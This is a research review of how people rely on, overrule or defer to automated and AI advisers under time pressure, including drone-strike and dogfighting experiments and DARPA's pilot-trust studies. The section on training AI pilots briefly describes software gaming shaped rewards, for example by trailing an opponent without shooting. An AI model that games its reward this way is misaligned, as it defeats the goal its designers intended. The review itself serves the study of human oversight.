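Rieger and Manzey (2024), in *Understanding the Impact of Time Pressure and Automation Support*, had people search for target letters in simulated medical images, alone or with a highly reliable aid. Time pressure made them worse at telling images with a target from images without one when they worked alone, but not measurably worse when they had the aid. Participants uncovered less of the image when they were hurried and when they had the aid, which suggests that they followed its advice without checking it thoroughly. Person and aid together still did worse than the aid alone, whether or not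 time was short.

The face-matching results help to explain how people who check so little can still do worse than the machine they follow. Out of 100 decisions, the system got about 8 wrong, while people using it got 21 wrong. Even if they had accepted every one of the system's errors, at least 13 of the 21 must have come from rejecting correct advice. In terms of the break-even condition, they wrongly overruled at least 14 per cent of the system's correct decisions, and even catching all of its errors could not have made up for that. Hurrying them further did not help, because they still overruled the system often enough to lose more than they gained.

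A supervisor with a low joint score can still be worth having where a missed error does far more harm than a needless override. But the comparison refutes a common argument for having someone check a machine, that two judgements must be better than one.

### Advice before or after the person's own judgement

Several experimenters have tried to protect people's judgement by asking for it before showing them an aid's advice. Two experiments on luggage X-rays allowed 4.5 or 9 seconds for each inspection. In one, the aid gave its advice before people inspected the bag, and time pressure lowered performance with or without the aid. In the other, people inspected the bag before they saw the advice, and time pressure lowered performance only among those who worked without an aid. People working with the aid mostly did worse than the aid alone. Because the two orders were tested in separate experiments,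 the comparison between them is less direct than if one experiment had tested both.

Swaroop, Buçinca and colleagues (2024) made the comparison directly in *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*. Participants played doctors who used a list of symptoms and a set of rules to prescribe one medicine to each sick alien. The best medicine earned full marks, one that treated fewer symptoms earned half, and a wrong one earned none. The AI recommended the best medicine 60 per cent of the time, a second-best one 20 per cent and a wrong one 20 per cent, which gave it an average score of 70 per cent. It also named a step in the reasoning that people could check. Hurried participants saw a 60-second timer for each alien that turned red at zero, but they could keep working after that.

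In the main experiment, 316 people worked for 20 minutes each, either with or without timers. The last column shows how often they chose the AI's medicine when it was wrong or second-best, which corresponds to misuse.

| Assistance | Timer | Average score | Seconds per puzzle | Misuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | 66% | 86 | – |
| None | Yes | 51% | 44 | – |
| Advice first | No | 77% | 76 | 41% |
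| Advice first | Yes | 74% | 41 | 59% |
| Own answer first | No | 79% | 79 | 36% |
| Own answer first | Yes | 76% | 55 | 44% |

Time pressure clearly raised misuse when the advice came first. The rise was smaller when people answered first, and Swaroop and colleagues call it marginal. They attribute the difference to anchoring, the tendency to start from the first answer one sees and adjust away from it. Adjusting takes effort, and people in a hurry stop sooner. Yet average scores did not differ significantly between the two orders, partly because people lost only half a mark for accepting a second-best medicine.

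People who saw the advice first also worked faster. At the average speeds in the table, a hurried person would finish about 29 puzzles in 20 minutes if they saw the advice first and 22 if they gave their own answer first. With advice first, they would win roughly 5 more points and lose 2.4 more. Showing the advice first is therefore better unless losing a point matters more than about twice as much as winning one. It might suit a doctor with a full waiting room, but probably not a supervisor whose mistakes can destroy an aircraft.

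In an earlier experiment, Swaroop and colleagues had 159 people alternate between five-minute shifts with and without timers. When the advice came first, misuse rose from 51 per cent without timers to 56 per cent with them, but the rise was not significant. People who had worked a timed shift kept working in much the same way once the timers were gone, which made the two conditions harder to compare. This resembles the lasting habit of the 72 students, and it may be one reason why effects are weaker in experiments that test the same people with and without time pressure.

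Asking people for their own answer before showing them advice helped most among those who often followed bad advice. Swaroop and colleagues split participants into two halves by how often they did this. On hard puzzles under time pressure, the half that did so more often scored 55 per cent when they saw the advice first and 70 per cent when they answered first. The other half scored about the same either way but took longer when they answered first. The analysis was exploratory, but people's tendency to misuse advice in the first half of a session predicted their tendency in the second, so a display could in principle use early behaviour to select which people to ask for an answer first.

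Having people answer before they see the AI's advice has a drawback besides the extra time. Swaroop and colleagues cite research in which experts who had already worked out an answer may have paid less attention to good advice. They also report that, in Cao and colleagues (2023), cutting the time to look at a problem before answering did not consistently change reliance. Cutting the time to reconsider after seeing the AI's advice usually reduced reliance, presumably because people kept the answer they had. When people answer first, a deadline on reconsidering can therefore turn misuse (relying on the AI too much) into disuse (relying on it too little).

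A supervisor of an AI pilot will rarely have time to work out an answer after the aircraft begins to turn, but they can form one beforehand, as the supervisor in the opening example did by expecting a left turn. This takes little effort and gives the supervisor something to compare the turn with. It also makes a good manoeuvre that they did not expect look like a fault.

### Advice that arrives late

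Another way to leave room for a person's judgement is to delay the advice. *The Timing Dependencies of Trust* (Baker, Hinton and colleagues, 2026), a preprint funded by a British defence laboratory, reports an experiment in which 17 people in virtual-reality headsets watched the ground from a simulated drone in poor light. As each object came into view, a sighting mark appeared over it for 2.5 seconds, and participants had to press a button to classify the object as "target" or "non-target" before the mark vanished. The mark turned red or blue to show the AI's classification. One AI answered at once and was right 78 per cent of the time, while the other took between about 0.9 and 1.6 seconds and was right 90 per cent of the time.

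When the advice was correct, people were right 87.1 per cent of the time with the instant AI and 90.3 per cent with the delayed one. When it was wrong, they were right 50.2 per cent of the time with the instant AI, which is about chance, and 61.1 per cent with the delayed one. Weighting these figures by how often each AI was wrong gives an overall accuracy for people and AI together of roughly 79 per cent with the instant AI and 87 per cent with the delayed one, compared with 78 and 90 per cent for the AIs alone.

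Baker and colleagues conclude that instant advice produced "blind compliance" while delay let people form their own view. The design cannot establish this because the faster AI was also less accurate. This difference in accuracy might even have hidden part of the benefit of delay. In the 2022 Strickland experiment, people gave more weight to a more reliable aid, which should make its errors harder to resist. But some participants may have pressed the button before the delayed advice appeared. For them, the delay would have worked by removing the advice, and it would have removed good advice too.

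Other weaknesses make the 11-point difference uncertain. At the programmed error rates, each person received about 33 wrong recommendations from the instant AI and only 15 from the delayed one. The paper also describes its design inconsistently. In one passage, the six blocks of trials all take place in poor light and are split between the two AIs. In another, they are split between low and high workload. Baker and colleagues need to clarify which blocks produced the results.

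The researchers simulated teams by combining the 17 people's separate answers in every possible group of two, four, six and eight. When the AI's advice was wrong, simulated teams of eight reached 74 per cent accuracy with the instant AI and 100 per cent with the delayed one. The simulation produced more than 11 million team decisions, but these are not independent evidence because they all reuse the same 17 people's answers. It does illustrate the danger that advice which misleads everyone in the same way leaves a team with no independent opinion to correct it.

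Even if delay works, it suits some decisions better than others. A system can hold back its recommendation on a target while a person looks at the image, because nothing happens until that person approves, but an aircraft that must turn to avoid traffic cannot wait a second and a half for its supervisor to assess the situation.

### Showing the machine's reasoning

Designers can show the reasons for the advice instead of changing when it comes. *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* describes a common scheme in which a display can show three levels of information: the proposed action, the reasons for it, and the predicted outcome with its uncertainty. For the turning aircraft, these might be a right turn, a track of traffic crossing from the left, and a forecast that the aircraft will pass half a mile behind that traffic.

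A group at the University of Western Australia has tested displays that show a machine's reasoning in a task where people assign an uncrewed vehicle to a mission. In the version described in *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, participants see a map with a search area and two vehicles and choose the better vehicle for each of 150 missions. Tatasciore and Loft, in *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure*, gave people either 25 or 12 seconds to accept or reject the machine's choice. With 12 seconds, they made more errors and reported a higher workload. A display that showed more of the machine's reasoning improved their decisions and raised their trust, but it did not reduce the harm from time pressure.

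This result is encouraging. Suppose, with invented figures, that the fuller display raises accuracy from 80 to 85 per cent when people have 25 seconds, and from 74 to 79 per cent when they have 12. Time pressure still lowers accuracy by 6 points, but the display helps hurried people by 5. Tatasciore and Loft conclude that time pressure can affect how people process even highly transparent information, so the benefit may well disappear at shorter limits. Twelve seconds is long enough to read a few items on a display, but a supervisor with four seconds might not get past the first.

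More information on a screen does not necessarily slow people down. In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, an experiment without a time-pressure condition, people who saw more of the automation's reasoning made correct decisions faster and reported less workload. In *Deciphering Automation Transparency*, Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues tried to separate the effect of showing the reasoning from the effect of giving a recommendation. The extra information improved decisions only when it came with a recommendation. The researchers had expected it to help most without one, because people would then study it more closely, and people did seem to do so. Perhaps it is easier to check a recommendation against the facts than to decide from the facts alone.

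The main danger is that an explanation makes advice more persuasive without making errors easier to spot. *Transparent Automated Advice* notes that some studies found no benefit from showing the reasoning, and others found worse decisions because people tended to agree with the advice. If an AI pilot had the other aircraft's position wrong, it would still display a coherent reason for its turn, based on that position. The supervisor could catch the mistake only with a separate source of information about the traffic.

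### Why the results differ

An aid's reliability matters mainly relative to what the person could do alone. In the face-matching task, people were right 65 per cent of the time unaided and the system 92 per cent, so almost any increase in reliance would have helped. The luggage screeners who had 5 or 10 seconds were slightly better than their aid, so relying on it more would have hurt. The alien puzzles fall between these cases. Hurried people scored 51 per cent alone, the AI 70, and the two together 74 to 76, so the people added something even though the deadline had made them much worse than the AI.

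The difficulty of checking the AI's answer helps explain that exception. In the puzzle task, all the evidence stayed on the screen, and the AI pointed to a step that people could verify in a moment. The face-matching participants could compare the system's answer only with their memory and their confidence, because the faces had gone by the time it appeared. The luggage screeners could check, but slowly, a sixteenth of the image at a time. On trials with no weapon, they searched less when they were hurried and also when they had the aid. Checking an AI pilot's turn resembles the face-matching task if the supervisor cannot see the traffic, and the puzzle task if the display marks the traffic and the predicted miss distance.

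Experimenters also choose what happens when time runs out, and this can influence the results. Rieger and colleagues told participants that a late response would count as "no threat". Time pressure raised the rate of missed weapons by 9.4 percentage points and the rate of false alarms by only 4. Some of those misses may have come from participants who had not decided before the deadline. A supervisor on the loop works under a similar rule, because the aircraft continues unless the supervisor intervenes.

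Payment differed widely between the experiments, and in most of them participants lost little by making a mistake. The luggage screeners received course credit or nine euros regardless of how well they did. Swaroop and colleagues paid participants seven dollars, plus three more for the best performer in each condition. The Strickland conflict task, however, heavily penalized accepting bad advice, which gave people a strong reason to check for themselves.

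Studies that varied the stakes found conflicting effects. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), financial incentives made people more accurate when they had AI advice but much less likely to ask for it. In *Raising the Stakes*, people with more to lose tended, if anything, to accept more wrong advice. In *Stress and Motivation on Reliance Decisions with Automation*, McGuire and Bernkopf put some participants through a standard stress test and offered some of them money, then gave them a reliable and an unreliable AI partner in turn. Both stress and money changed how people used the reliable partner, and money had the stronger effect.

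McGuire and Bernkopf also found that people took longer to reject advice than to accept it, especially advice from the reliable partner. People who were both stressed and working for money made the slowest decisions. Correct objections were slow in the Strickland experiment too, and stress and high stakes may slow them further.

### Students and trained crews

Most participants in these experiments had never done the job the task imitated. The 45 luggage screeners were novices, Baker's participants had an average age of 24, and the 73 people in the first experiment of *Adaptable Automation Transparency* were undergraduates who worked for course credit and a bonus of up to 30 Australian dollars. They learned the task and the machine in an hour or two. A pilot, by contrast, has years of practice reading traffic and may have been told in detail how the software fails.

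Training affects whether a deadline that makes people rely on an aid helps or harms their performance. If skilled crews do better alone than the aid does, such a deadline will do harm, even though it might help a student. The size of an effect in a student sample is therefore a poor guide to its size in a squadron, where the effect could even be reversed. Swaroop and colleagues mention earlier research suggesting that experts may behave much like online volunteers, but add that nobody knows whether this holds under time pressure.

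Experts also do worse when rushed. Hua and colleagues cite research in which professional facial examiners, like novices, performed worse when they saw the faces for 2 seconds instead of 30. Highly trained examiners reliably beat novices at this task, but other professionals with experience of it often do not, so years in a job poorly predict how well someone will catch a machine's errors.

Experiments with military participants are rarer. In *The Impact of Time Constraints on Moral Decision-Making during Human-AI Interaction*, military participants had either 15 or 4 seconds to decide on an attack. PsyPost's *study on fighter pilots and drone swarms* describes experienced pilots who monitored four simulated CCAs for errors while choosing one for a strike. The pilots' trust in the reliable aircraft did not fall significantly, although earlier research had suggested that one unreliable machine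 would lower trust in the others. This result suggests that the pilots judged each aircraft separately, but the study may also have been too small to detect a drop in trust.

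## Experiments in which a machine advises whether to attack

An operator may kill the wrong people by following bad advice about an attack, or let an attacker through by rejecting good advice. Researchers have studied such decisions in several experiments, mostly with civilians, though newer studies have included cadets and officers.

### Friend or enemy aircraft

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) tested whether people who know more about AI rely on it more. About 1,000 adults took part in each of nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Each person learned to tell their own country's military aircraft from an adversary's by the shape of the wings and tail, and practised on five pictures with feedback. They then judged ten more pictures that hid part of the aircraft, with 10 or 7 seconds for each. After answering, they usually received an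 adviser's opinion and could change their answer. The experimenters randomly varied whether the adviser was an AI or a human analyst, whether it was described as thoroughly tested or still in testing, and whether it was right.

Horowitz and Kahn predicted that reliance on AI would rise and then fall as people knew more about it. People who know nothing about AI may avoid it, those who know a little may overrate it, and those who know a lot may recognise its limits. To test this, they combined each person's familiarity with AI, experience of using it and score on two quiz questions into an index of AI background from 0 to 1. On their fitted curve, people at the bottom of the index changed their answer in 20 per cent of rounds with AI advice, compared with 25 per cent for people in the middle and 16 per cent for those at the top.

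The fall is less certain than the rise. The published coefficients give 16 per cent only at an index of 1, but nobody in the sample scored above about 0.9, and three-quarters scored below about 0.31. At 0.9 the formula gives about 19 per cent, close to where the curve began. The raw averages also decline in the top quarter of the sample, so some of the fall is probably real.

The AI was wrong about half of the time, so people who changed their answers less often did not necessarily use its advice well. Horowitz and Kahn have better evidence of how well people used the advice, from participants who did badly during practice. They counted the changes that either corrected an error or introduced one. Among participants with the least AI background, about 50 per cent of these changes were corrections, compared with nearly 70 per cent among those with the most.

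The average participant got 2.65 of the five practice pictures right, little better than chance. People who got none right later changed their answer in more than 25 per cent of rounds with AI advice, compared with 18 per cent for people who got all five right. The rate was about 3.5 percentage points higher in harder rounds, but the analysis combines shorter time limits and more obscured aircraft in one measure of difficulty, so the effect of time alone is unknown.

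Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, repeated the experiment with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 people from the earlier sample who were 25 or younger and had attended university. In the easier rounds, where a careful person could check the answer against the picture, cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice 3.9 per cent of the time and the public 9.0 per cent. Those percentages include rounds in which the AI was right. For only the rounds in which the AI was wrong, they estimated 8.3 per cent for cadets and 18.2 per cent for the public, after adjusting for other differences.

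Cadets got 77 per cent of practice pictures right, compared with 52 per cent for the public, but the adjustment accounted for practice scores, AI background, attitudes to AI, age and sex. AI background made no detectable difference in that analysis, which fits poorly with the earlier curve and with the idea that lessons about AI protected the cadets. The cadets may have differed from the public in ways the survey did not measure. They had chosen a military career, fewer than half of those invited took part, and they answered in 2025, three years after the public.

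The two groups had similar levels of general trust in AI, scoring 0.61 and 0.59 on an index of attitudes. Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as thoroughly tested, but the description made almost no difference to the public.

Both groups seemed to reject correct advice in about 45 per cent of rounds, but this figure is doubtful. Kahn and colleagues write that they counted only rounds in which the AI contradicted the person's first answer. Yet their totals, 1,592 rounds for the public and 516 for the cadets, are about what they would get by counting every easier round with AI advice. If they did count them all, people who were right at first and kept their answer after the AI agreed would count as rejecting correct advice. Cadets presumably made fewer first errors, so they could have accepted corrections more readily than the public and still produced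 the same 45 per cent.

### A robot that disagrees at random

In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) had participants act as drone operators and identify targets from memory. Participants saw eight aerial pictures of buildings for 0.65 seconds each, with a tick marking enemies and a wavy line marking civilians. One picture then came back without its mark, and participants had to say which mark it had carried, with no time limit. They rated their confidence, received a robot's opinion, answered again and decided whether to fire a missile.

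The robot introduced itself as fallible. In fact it agreed with half of each person's first answers and disagreed with the other half, regardless of which were right. Participants did this 12 times and never learned whether an answer was correct.

| | 135 students | 423 adults online |
|---|---|---|
| First answers that were right | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Answers reversed when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
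| Answers that were right after the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |
| Decisions to fire or withdraw that went against the first answer when the robot disagreed | 61.9% | 66.7% |

The robot's appearance made little difference. Students reversed their answers about as often for a robot on a screen as for a life-size humanoid in the room. Online, a plain machine that showed its answer in a text box persuaded people in 65.1 per cent of disagreements, compared with 67.9 per cent for a talking humanoid. People's confidence in their first answer mattered more, as in the face-matching experiment. Students who reversed their answer had been 49 per cent confident on average, and those who kept it had been 66 per cent confident. People in both samples were less willing to reverse a judgement that a building held civilians than a judgement that it held enemies.

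Holbrook and colleagues call this overtrust. They suggest that people might have concluded that the robot was faulty because it disagreed with them half of the time, but 12 rounds are too few to show that. Two observers who are each right 72 per cent of the time, and whose errors are unrelated, disagree about 40 per cent of the time, or in roughly five rounds out of 12, and the robot disagreed in six. A participant who felt they were only guessing would have expected even a perfect robot to disagree with them half of the time.

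It is reasonable to defer to a machine that one believes to be competent. If the robot is exactly as accurate as the person, each is equally likely to be right when they disagree, so switching to the robot's answer does not reduce accuracy on average. The online participants rated the robot as better at the task than themselves, and most of their reversals made sense given that belief. The belief was mistaken, but the experiment gave them almost no way to test it.

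### Planning and ordering strikes in a hurry

*Effects of Time Pressure on the Use of an Automated Decision Support* (Boussemart, Donmez and colleagues, 2009) studied a slower kind of decision. Sixteen people, mostly MIT students, matched Tomahawk cruise missiles to a list of missions. They had to obey fixed rules, such as which warhead a mission needed, while trying to cover the most important missions with the missiles most likely to hit. An automatic planner could produce a plan that obeyed the rules but was usually not the best available. Participants had five minutes in the relaxed version. In the hurried version, new orders reversed the priorities after three and a half minutes, which left 90 seconds to plan again.

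The odds that participants would use the planner were twice as high in the hurried version (95 per cent confidence interval 1.16 to 3.42), but their scores did not differ significantly. The new orders changed the task as well as the time available. Someone whose plan has just become obsolete has a reason to ask for another even without a deadline, so the extra use may have had little to do with haste.

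Several participants said afterwards that they should have used the planner after the new orders, but had been under too much pressure to think of it. Others had refused to use it because they did not know how it worked and expected to do better by hand. An experienced US Air Force officer, used to planning flights with a computer, accepted its plans as good enough. The participant with the best score in the hurried version trusted the planner and made a small change to its plan. Boussemart and colleagues acknowledge that the training was probably too short. Haste can evidently cause disuse as well as misuse when people have not practised handing work to the machine.

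In *The Impact of Time Constraints on Moral Decision-Making during Human-AI Interaction*, the deadline was closer to the one a supervisor faces while watching an aircraft turn. The participants, 36 cadets and officers at Belgium's Royal Military Academy, played drone operators who had either 15 or 4 seconds to decide whether to attack, with or without AI advice. They attacked in 95.8 per cent of the scenarios that clearly justified it and 1.8 per cent of those that clearly ruled it out. They attacked in 60 per cent of the hard cases, where an attack would probably harm civilians or infrastructure but holding back could endanger allied troops. The researchers report no effect of either the time limit or the advice on how often people attacked.

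This null result is weak evidence about how much participants relied on the AI, because the paper does not report the AI's accuracy or how often it recommended an attack. If the AI recommended attacking in half of the hard cases and holding back in the rest, participants could have followed it often while the overall share of attacks barely changed.

Participants felt slightly less responsible for their decisions with AI advice than without it, averaging 69 compared with 75 on a scale from −100 to 100. They averaged 71 under the four-second limit and 73 under the longer one. The paper connects the effect of time with overreliance, but people given only four seconds may feel less responsible simply because they had less time to think.

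### From the laboratory to a real attack

Many of these participants were right about half of the time. An air force would not let anyone that inaccurate identify aircraft, so these participants do not resemble trained operators. Holbrook and colleagues say that their task "bears no resemblance to real-world military threat-detection procedures" and call for studies of soldiers, police officers and emergency medical staff.

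The invented error rates are a bigger obstacle. When there are two possible answers, an adviser that is right half of the time provides no information, and no military would knowingly field one. If the robot had been right 95 per cent of the time, with errors unrelated to the students' own, it would have been right in 88 per cent of disagreements. If the students had still reversed their decisions in 58 per cent of those disagreements, their accuracy would have risen from 72 to about 85 per cent. It would have reached 95 per cent if they had always deferred to the robot. The same rate of reversal that counts as misuse when the advice is random would therefore count as disuse, because the students would have deferred too rarely.

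The robot's advice was random, so none of the reversals could have been a response to its skill. They show how much people will defer to a machine before they have any record of its performance, even when it warns them that it can be wrong. Operators are in a similar position when they receive a new decision aid, or an update that changes how an old one behaves. Training would have to overcome this tendency to defer, or at least give operators enough experience of the machine's errors to make their trust better informed.

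It is harder to say how strong the tendency is outside Holbrook's task. The MIT students who refused to use the planner showed the opposite tendency, perhaps because the experimenters had told them that its plans were usually not the best. The West Point cadets followed wrong advice much less often than the public did, which suggests that deference is not fixed. But comparing two existing groups cannot establish that training caused the difference. Researchers could test this by randomly assigning cadets to different courses before giving them the task.

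No lives were at stake in any of these experiments. Holbrook and colleagues tried to make the decision feel serious by showing participants pictures of children and of the damage from a drone strike. Participants were reluctant to reclassify civilians as enemies, which suggests that this partly worked. With real lives at stake, operators might check more carefully, or they might be more willing to share the decision with a machine. Laboratory studies that raised the stakes with money produced conflicting results, so they do not show which is more likely.

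Most participants also spent less than an hour with their adviser, whereas a squadron would work with the same system for months. *Robots in the moral loop* (Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues, 2025) came closer to that, with 62 US military cadets who spent three months on a course working with an assistant that helped them gather intelligence and check targets. The assistant was a robot for 41 of them and a person for the other 21. The cadets then chose among five ways of dividing deaths between soldiers and civilians in an imagined war.

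When the assistant advised the cadets to minimise total deaths, which meant sacrificing more civilians, 48 per cent changed their answer, and it made almost no difference whether the assistant was a robot or a human. Of the 30 who changed, 28 changed again after the assistant gave the opposite advice, and about half of the 30 ended with their original answer. Long acquaintance had not stopped these cadets from being swayed by advice. But no group answered repeatedly without advice, so some may have changed their minds only because the researchers kept asking. Since the human assistant had about as much influence as the robot, the cadets may have been deferring to a colleague, whether human or machine.

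The experiments may understate reliance in some respects. Horowitz and Kahn, Holbrook, and Tossell all asked people for their own answer before showing them the advice, an order that seemed to reduce misuse in the alien-medicine puzzles. A targeting display that opens with a recommendation could lead to more misuse than they found. Participants also decided alone, while an operator in a military unit follows procedures written by others. Kahn and colleagues point out that such procedures could instruct personnel to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants, whatever the operator's own inclination, and suggest studying this with teams.

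The aircraft task also could not measure failures to act when a machine gives no warning, because participants could revise an answer only after receiving advice. A supervisor on the loop can make that error. If an uncrewed aircraft begins attacking the wrong target and its software reports nothing unusual, the supervisor must notice the mistake unprompted and in time to stop the attack.

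## Measuring pilots' trust in flight while an AI manoeuvres the aircraft

Unlike the volunteers in the attack experiments, a pilot whose jet is flown by software is in danger from the machine they are judging. DARPA built a research programme, Air Combat Evolution (ACE), around that situation. Its test case is the dogfight, a fight between aircraft close enough to see each other. DARPA (2019) announced ACE as a way to increase trust in combat autonomy. According to the agency, new fighter pilots learn to dogfight because it refines their performance and their trust. It said an AI pilot would have to master dogfighting before a human pilot could leave the flying to software and command the wider battle. In Nextgov's *Critical Update*, Dan Javorsek, who managed the programme, compared working with such software to riding a horse, which has a mind of its own.

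Since more trust is not always better, ACE's researchers also needed to find out how much trust the software deserved.

### How the AI pilots learned to fight

*AlphaDogfight Trials* (DeMay, White and colleagues, 2022) describes how the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory trained AI pilots for ACE's opening competition using reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error. At each moment of a simulated fight, the software receives the state of both aircraft and chooses an action. The simulator then calculates what happens next and returns a reward, which may be negative. Training adjusts the software to maximise the total reward over a whole fight. The result is a policy, a rule that gives an action for any state.

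The software learns little from a reward that comes only at the end of a fight, since thousands of control movements may have led to a single win or loss. Developers can add smaller rewards along the way, such as one for getting behind the opponent, but software may then collect them in unintended ways. It might follow an opponent indefinitely without shooting. The laboratory instead started the software on easier tasks and moved it towards the full fight as it improved.

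The AI pilot trained mostly against earlier versions of itself. Each new version fought a pool of old ones, meeting the stronger ones more often. Once it won often enough, the laboratory added a copy to the pool and trained the next version. This training didn't require human pilots to show it how to fight. The simulator ran much faster than real time, and for the later flights the AI pilots trained on "billions" of simulations, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications*.

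This kind of training can produce software that fights very well but is hard to supervise. The training rewards the software for winning, whether or not a person in the cockpit would expect its manoeuvres or could follow them.

### What the AlphaDogfight Trials tested

Eight teams entered AI pilots in the trials, which ended with three days of public fights in August 2020. The winner, from a small company called Heron Systems, beat Lockheed Martin's entry by 16 kills to 4 in the final. It then won all five fights against a graduate of the F-16 weapons instructor course, call sign Banger. It won most of them with very accurate gunfire moments after the two aircraft first passed each other. Banger survived the early passes only in the fifth fight, by manoeuvring hard out of the plane of the turn.

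Five straight wins do not show conclusively that the software was much better than this pilot. Software that won only 55 per cent of fights against the same pilot would still win five in a row about once in 20 attempts. The conditions also favoured the software. DeMay and colleagues acknowledge that it had perfect information about both aircraft, while a real fighter must find its opponent with sensors. Banger wore a virtual-reality headset in a room and could not feel the forces that help a pilot sense what an aircraft is doing. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that ACE's simulations also lacked rules against overloading the airframe, which the team had to add before the software flew a real jet.

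The trials showed that software could learn to dogfight, which was what DARPA wanted to find out. DeMay and colleagues also present the result as one way to build people's confidence in automated partners. But Banger was the software's opponent and never had to decide whether to leave it in control. A pilot who watched the fights could learn that the software shot well, but not how to tell when it was about to make a mistake.

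### A pilot in the back seat of an L-29

ACE's researchers put pilots in a real jet to study that decision. The software company SoarTech led the first phase of the trust research, with support from the University of Iowa's Operator Performance Laboratory and two other firms, according to Halldale's *DARPA Selects SoarTech to Measure Human*. The Iowa laboratory flies L-29s, two-seat training jets nearly 60 years old, which it has fitted with modern displays, data links and sensors.

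On a test flight, the software works out how to fight an opposing aircraft and issues commands, which a safety pilot carries out by hand. The evaluating pilot, whose trust is under study, sits in the back and believes the AI is flying. This pilot has a battle-management task on a cockpit display, but can look up at any time to check on the fight and can also disengage the AI. Sensors record where the evaluating pilot looks and how the pilot's body responds.

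Psychologists call this a Wizard of Oz design, because a hidden person does part of the machine's work. The design let the laboratory study reactions to an AI pilot without connecting experimental software to the controls of an old jet. It also included parts of the job that a desktop experiment leaves out, such as the forces of a hard turn and the presence of another aircraft nearby.

The arrangement makes the results harder to interpret in two ways. A skilled safety pilot may smooth out abrupt commands, so the AI seems to fly better than it would alone. The evaluating pilot also knows that having another qualified pilot aboard reduces the risk, so one who stays relaxed through a steep turn may be trusting the safety pilot rather than the AI.

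### Reading trust from eyes, workload and takeovers

Highland, Schnell and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Human Objective Real-Time Trust of Autonomy Measures for Combat Aviation*, used this approach with nine pilots and nine combat scenarios. They wanted to measure trust during the fight because a questionnaire afterwards depends on memory and comes too late to warn anyone. They recorded whether pilots disengaged the AI, how much pilots looked up from their task to check on it, and how hard pilots were working mentally.

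If one pilot spends 6 seconds of a one-minute fight checking the AI and another spends 30, the first appears to trust it more. Gaze is a more practical measure than disengagement because it provides data every second, while pilots may disengage the AI only once in a day's flying or not at all. Measuring workload helps show how demanding the checking is, since looking up often is harder for a pilot who is straining to keep up with the task than for one with time to spare.

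Each measure has an innocent explanation as well, though, and the readings below illustrate the problem.

| What the sensors record | Possible meaning for trust | Another explanation |
|---|---|---|
| The pilot rarely looks up | Confidence in the AI | The task is too absorbing |
| The pilot often looks up | Doubt about the AI | The other aircraft is close, or the task is easy |
| Workload rises | Worry about the AI | The manoeuvre is physically hard |
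| The pilot disengages the AI | Distrust | The pilot trusts the AI in general but has seen a fault |

In an Iowa master's thesis, *An exploration of pilot workload and attention in autonomously piloted fighter aircraft*, Thompson (2022) examined possible causes of high workload, including the distance between the aircraft, their relative positions and the information on the pilot's displays. Researchers need to know what raises workload before they can treat it as a sign of trust. If every close pass makes pilots work harder, a peak in workload during one may have nothing to do with the AI.

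Highland and colleagues checked their measures against conventional trust ratings and concluded that all three could indicate trust in real time. With nine pilots, it is hard to tell how far the pattern would hold for others. According to DARPA, the people who flew for the laboratory were Air Force test pilots, and looking for faults is part of their job. An ordinary squadron pilot might check less or be more alarmed by the same turn.

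The researchers acknowledge that they still have to sort the trust they measured into appropriate trust, overtrust and undertrust. According to the Corridor Business Journal's *UI flight expert briefs DARPA on AI in aerial combat*, the project aimed to learn whether pilots trusted the AI or took over "when appropriate". The sensors can record a takeover but cannot show whether it was appropriate.

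### Comparing trust with what the software can do

Taylor (2022), in *Toward Calibrating Trust in Autonomy*, a SoarTech conference talk, set out what that judgement would require. Taking a scheme from the researchers Okamura and Yamada, he compared three probabilities:

- P(auto), the chance that the AI will succeed at the task
- P(man), the chance that the pilot would succeed by hand
- P(trust), the pilot's own estimate of P(auto)

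A pilot overtrusts the AI when

P(trust) > P(man) > P(auto),

and undertrusts it when

P(trust) < P(man) < P(auto).

Suppose a pilot would win from a certain position 70 per cent of the time. If the software would win 50 per cent of the time but the pilot believes it would win 85 per cent, the pilot leaves it in control and is less likely to win. If the software would win 90 per cent of the time but the pilot believes it would win 60 per cent, the pilot takes over and is also less likely to win. A pilot who believes this better software would win 75 per cent of the time still underrates it, but correctly leaves it in control. Lee and See would still call that distrust, but under Taylor's scheme it is not a problem, because it doesn't lead to a wrong decision.

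At best, the cockpit sensors help to estimate only P(trust). P(auto) has to be estimated from a record of how the software has performed in similar positions, and it can change within seconds during a fight. P(man) differs from pilot to pilot. Without all three, researchers cannot tell whether a pilot gazing steadily at the battle display is making good use of the AI or is about to lose because of it.

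SoarTech tried showing pilots some of this information. Its display, in a virtual-reality cockpit, showed whether the AI classified its position as offensive, neutral or defensive, and gave an estimated chance of winning in the next 30 seconds. It was also meant to warn of the direction and force of the next manoeuvre. Pilots found the position indicator useful, although some wanted it only when the aircraft was on the defensive. The chance of winning was hard to compute, and Taylor noted that the estimate would be useful only if it was reliable. The software also revised its assessments several times a second, so the designers had to slow the display to a pace people could follow.

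Taylor warned that a poor display could reduce trust in software that was flying well. He added that a system for matching trust to capability must sometimes lower pilots' trust in the AI. This is in tension with ACE's stated aim, but a display that could only raise trust would be useless in the fights where pilots most needed to take over.

### A system that directs the pilot's attention

Pilots supervising an AI need to check its flying often enough to catch a bad manoeuvre while leaving themselves time for the battle. Smith and Schnell (2026), in *Calibrating Pilot Awareness in Autonomous Combat Aircraft*, tested a system meant to help pilots divide their attention. Participants flew through live combat manoeuvres with software "simulated to be in control" of the aircraft, and did combat tasks unrelated to flying, both with and without the system. The researchers tracked gaze, head position,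 workload, task performance and trust.

With the system on, pilots did better at their tasks, reported more trust and had a lower workload. The system's prompts could explain all three results. As a rough illustration, a pilot who looks up for 2 seconds in every 8 spends 15 seconds of each minute checking. If the system instead prompts three 2-second checks a minute, the pilot gains 9 seconds a minute for other work. The pilot may also feel safer, expecting a prompt when something needs attention.

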